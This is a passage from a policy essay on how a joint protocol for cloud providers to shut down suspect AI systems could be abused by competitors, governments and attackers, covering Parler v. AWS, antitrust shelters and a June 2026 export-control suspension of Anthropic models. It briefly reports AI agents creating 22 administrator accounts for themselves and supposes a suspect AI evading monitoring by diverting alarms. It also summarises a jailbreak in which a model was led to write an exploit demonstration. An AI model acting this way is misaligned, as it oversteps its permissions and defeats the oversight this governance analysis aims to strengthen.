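The best-known American lawsuit over a cloud company's refusal of service came after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 9 January AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account the next day, because Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Google and Apple dropped Parler's app from their stores at about the same time, and several other suppliers stopped serving it.

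Parler sued AWS on 11 January, claiming that AWS had conspired with Twitter, an AWS customer that competed with Parler, and had broken a contract that required 30 days' notice of termination. AWS replied that it had not discussed the suspension with Twitter and that Parler had broken the contract first.

On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service. She called Parler's evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight" and found that the contract let AWS act immediately if a customer broke its terms. The ruling was preliminary, and Parler dropped the federal case in March before the court reached a final one. It then sued in state court on other grounds.

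AWS's position was strong because Parler couldn't show an agreement. A customer suspended under a joint protocol would start from a much better position than Parler did, because its lawyers could present the signed document. They would still have to prove that the agreement was unreasonable, unless the court treated it as illegal per se.

The dispute also shows that a court can do little for a customer in the first days. Parler waited ten days for a ruling and was offline for about five weeks, until it found another host. Many small software companies would lose most of their customers in that time, so the protocol itself has to provide protection against abuse that works within hours.

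### Legal shelters

Companies could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the department could encourage AI developers to apply. Cloud companies could apply too, preferably with a complete draft of their arrangement, because the risk depends on the details. A letter does not prevent lawsuits by private parties or states. The process can be slow, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the federal antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

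General guidance would help companies that can't afford a review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market policy group, has asked the agencies to include safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity in any new guidelines.

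A statutory exemption would give much stronger protection. The existing law on joint research gives qualifying projects rule-of-reason treatment and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects sharing a warning but not jointly acting on it. Felstead proposes extending the research law to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with time limits and review. An amendment on an antitrust exemption for AI, submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026, would have denied protection to companies that the Attorney General or the FTC found to be acting in bad faith. Any new exemption would have to cover refusals of service explicitly, because one written for developers' pauses might not protect a cloud company that closed an account.

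#### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

A third possibility already exists in law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President sponsor agreements among companies that help with national defence. The original version gave "sweeping antitrust immunity" to anything companies did at the President's request under such an agreement, according to White & Case (2020). The current version, in the U.S. Code, has many more conditions:

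1. The President, or an official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that include the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC or their delegates. The government normally announces each meeting a week ahead and keeps a full transcript.
3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General finds in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.
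4. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

In return, companies have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits for actions within the agreement's scope, provided the government authorised and actively supervised it. They lose the defence if their opponent shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law. In an emergency they also have a defence against claims for breach of contract, although they must still limit the damage as far as possible. This could help a cloud company that suspends an innocent customer, but not in a European court.

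The section is still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among a few parts of the Act that do not expire. Most of the other powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress presumably extended them, since Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump used one on 22 October.

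The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to set up an agreement on medical supplies in August 2020, five months after the pandemic reached emergency levels in the United States. A notice in the Federal Register describes another agreement, which would create a consortium of nuclear fuel companies. Both show that companies in the same industry can obtain this protection, though neither involves cutting off customers.

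The rules on meetings could delay the response to an incident. Officials must notify the Attorney General, the FTC and Congress in writing before any meeting to carry out the agreement, and a federal employee has to attend. An emergency phone call between two cloud companies might count as a meeting. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on standard messages and actions, so that nobody has to discuss what to do, and by having a federal official on call.

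Section 708 probably offers the most complete legal protection available without a new law. However, it reduces the risk of abuse by competitors partly by giving more influence to the government, which starts the agreement, supervises it and can change or end it at any time.

### Governments

The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the best recent example of how an official order can stop a widely used AI service within hours, although it involved no joint protocol and there is no proof that anyone acted in bad faith.

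Anthropic offered Mythos, the less restricted of the two, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable was for the general public.

| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9th | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12th, 17:21 in Washington | Anthropic receives an export-control directive and disables both models for all customers |
| 26th | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations, reportedly about 100 |
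| 30th | The government lifts the controls, after 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable |

#### The stated ground and the effect

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government cited national security authorities but that its letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the source was Amazon. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) refers to reports that other companies had also warned officials.

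The directive covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that it did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

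Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. These checks would have let most American customers keep their service, but they would also have required Anthropic to collect sensitive information about every user in case such an order came.

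#### The criticism and the defence

Anthropic mainly objected that the method revealed nothing special. It later tested weaker models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese model could also do.

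Anthropic also objected to the standard of evidence. At the time of the suspension, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. No developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a clear and fair process set out in law.

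Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the outcome. The government also had reasons to act quickly. Fable was built on a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than nearly all human experts, and its safeguards were the main thing preventing the public from using that ability. Officials who saw one way around the safeguards could not immediately tell whether there were others. If a more general bypass had existed, waiting two weeks to find out could have been very harmful.

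The outcome gives some support to both sides. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, so the order led to a stronger safeguard, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that his department kept the right to bring back licensing requirements. A temporary restriction on Fable's cybersecurity functions might have been defensible, but the public evidence does not seem strong enough to justify withdrawing the whole model.

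#### Error or abuse

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so some people might suspect retaliation. A good-faith overreaction fits the known facts at least as well, particularly since the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. But because the government did not explain its concern in the letter, neither Anthropic's customers nor the public had a good way to tell which it was.

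Amazon's role is also hard to interpret. It competes with Anthropic but owns part of the company and resells its models, so it probably lost revenue from the suspension. There is no evidence that it acted in bad faith. Still, a company that wanted to hurt a competitor might find it safer to go to the government than to use a joint protocol. American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government to act against a rival, whatever their motive, unless the request is a sham.

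A shared standard for assessing reports might have helped. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the June method would score low on the first criterion. Officials could reject the score, but they would have to explain why they had acted on a low one.

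#### When abuse is clearer

Egypt's internet shutdown of January 2011 is a clear example of abuse by a government. During mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the authorities ordered internet providers to disconnect, and the main ones did so within minutes of each other. Most of the country was offline for about five days. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. The order was effective because the providers were technically able to act together.

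A joint protocol would give any government a similar list of contacts and tested procedures. Even without an official order, a coordinator that depended on government funding could yield to informal pressure and decide that a critic's AI service met the shutdown criteria. The US Supreme Court unanimously held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. The case involved a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. The ruling gives victims a basis for suing, though usually long after they have lost their service.

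The protocol could require a request from an official to meet the same trigger as any other report. If an official has the legal power to compel a shutdown, providers should ask for a written order that names the power, the accounts covered and the end date. Asking for these details might take a few minutes. Providers should also record any informal request. These steps would not stop a government like Mubarak's, but they would make it harder for officials in a country with working courts to hide what they had done.

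### Attackers

An attacker who forged an alarm or took control of the channel that carries shutdown instructions could use the protocol to cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. The attacker might be the suspect AI itself, which could try to have monitoring systems shut down or direct attention to innocent accounts while it kept operating elsewhere.

Criminals have already exploited technology companies' emergency procedures. In March 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who posed as police officers with urgent requests. Police can make such requests without a court order when someone is in danger, so companies feel pressure to answer quickly. The hackers' requests were part of a wider campaign in which some fake requests came from hacked police email accounts, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed them.

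Attackers who take over controls can do more direct harm. In December 2015 attackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and used their normal functions to disconnect about 225,000 customers for several hours. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts for themselves, suggests that AI agents may also try to obtain such access. Shutdown instructions should therefore travel through a separate system that ordinary administrator accounts can't reach.

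Forged alarms can also do harm when nobody acts on them. In the invented example with 200 AI systems and one detector, about 9% of alarms are real. If an attacker added one convincing forgery a month, that share would fall to about 1.6%. Staff would soon expect every alarm to be false, and the attacker could wait until then to start the real attack.

### What safeguards cost in speed

Authentication is the only main safeguard against abuse that has to come before a shutdown. The others can mostly come after the shutdown, so they add less delay than one might expect. The delays below are rough estimates.

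| Safeguard | Most useful against | Delay before a shutdown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated reports | Attackers | Seconds for a digital signature, about five minutes for a return call | A genuine sender can still lie |
| Automatic expiry | Competitors and governments | None | A suspect AI may still be dangerous when time runs out |
| Published reasons | Governments | None if they follow the shutdown | May reveal how providers detect suspect AIs |
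| Independent review | All three | None afterwards, but hours if required beforehand | Needs qualified people on call |
| Compensation | Competitors | None directly, but companies may hesitate | Hard to fund for large shutdowns |
| Penalties for bad-faith alarms | Competitors | None directly, but honest reporters may call their lawyers first | Bad faith is difficult to prove |

Providers should require stronger authentication for more disruptive measures. A digital signature is enough for preserving logs, because a forged request would do little harm. Suspending an account should also require a return call, just as a developer's declaration that it has lost control does. Powering down a site should require confirmation from two people in different places. Five minutes spent on these checks is a small part of the half-hour that a joint response might need, and the provider hosting a destructive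 agent can isolate it in the meantime.

The other providers' duty to keep the customer offline should expire automatically, though the suspension itself need not. After 24 hours, for example, each provider would have to restore service unless it received a renewed request with fresh evidence or chose to continue the suspension on its own judgement and at its own legal risk. This would make it hard for one company to keep a competitor offline with a single report. It might also help under antitrust law, because the joint refusal would be short and each provider would decide individually whether to extend it. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on a first suspension would be far too long for an ordinary business.

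The reasons for a shutdown can come in two stages. The customer should hear by phone, within about an hour, which rule its account triggered and how to challenge the decision. The public could get a short explanation within a month that leaves out detection methods. This would have helped the businesses affected in *Silver* and in June 2026, which could not properly answer accusations that nobody had explained to them.

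Independent review would cause the most delay if providers had to wait for it. In an emergency, a federal judge in the US can avoid a similar delay by issuing a temporary restraining order before the other side has had a chance to respond. The order must give the reason it couldn't wait, and normally expires within 14 days. The person affected can ask the judge to lift it at two days' notice, and the applicant normally has to put up money to cover the harm if the order turns out to be wrong. A joint protocol could copy this with much shorter deadlines, such as a first review within 24 hours by someone with no financial interest in any of the companies. Getting the government to put up money might be difficult, though, since federal agencies are exempt from doing so in court.

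A common compensation fund would be cheap if it covered only narrow measures. If 200 systems had a total of 2.4 wrongful suspensions a year, and each cost the customer $10,000, the fund would need about $24,000 a year, or $120 per system. Providers could pay that without arguing over who was at fault. A fund that size could not cover the shutdown of a cloud region. Claims should also be checked for fraud, because a customer might provoke a suspension to collect the money.

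Penalties may be the least reliable remedy for bad-faith alarms, though they seem the most direct. The copyright law behind takedown notices lets victims sue anyone who knowingly sends a false one. Few such suits have succeeded, partly because courts have excused senders who honestly believed their claim, even if the belief was unreasonable. A stricter rule would catch more abusers, but it would also lead honest engineers to consult a lawyer before reporting a suspect AI, which could delay the report by hours.

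It would be better to judge companies by their record. If a company's reports about competitors repeatedly turned out to be wrong, it could lose the right to make other providers act, without anyone having to prove what it intended. It could still send warnings and suspend its own customers. Companies with a stake in the suspended business or one of its competitors should disclose that stake when they make a report, and should not count towards a quorum. Disclosure takes seconds if the coordinator keeps a current list, but finding another party without a stake could take longer because the largest clouds have invested in so many AI developers.
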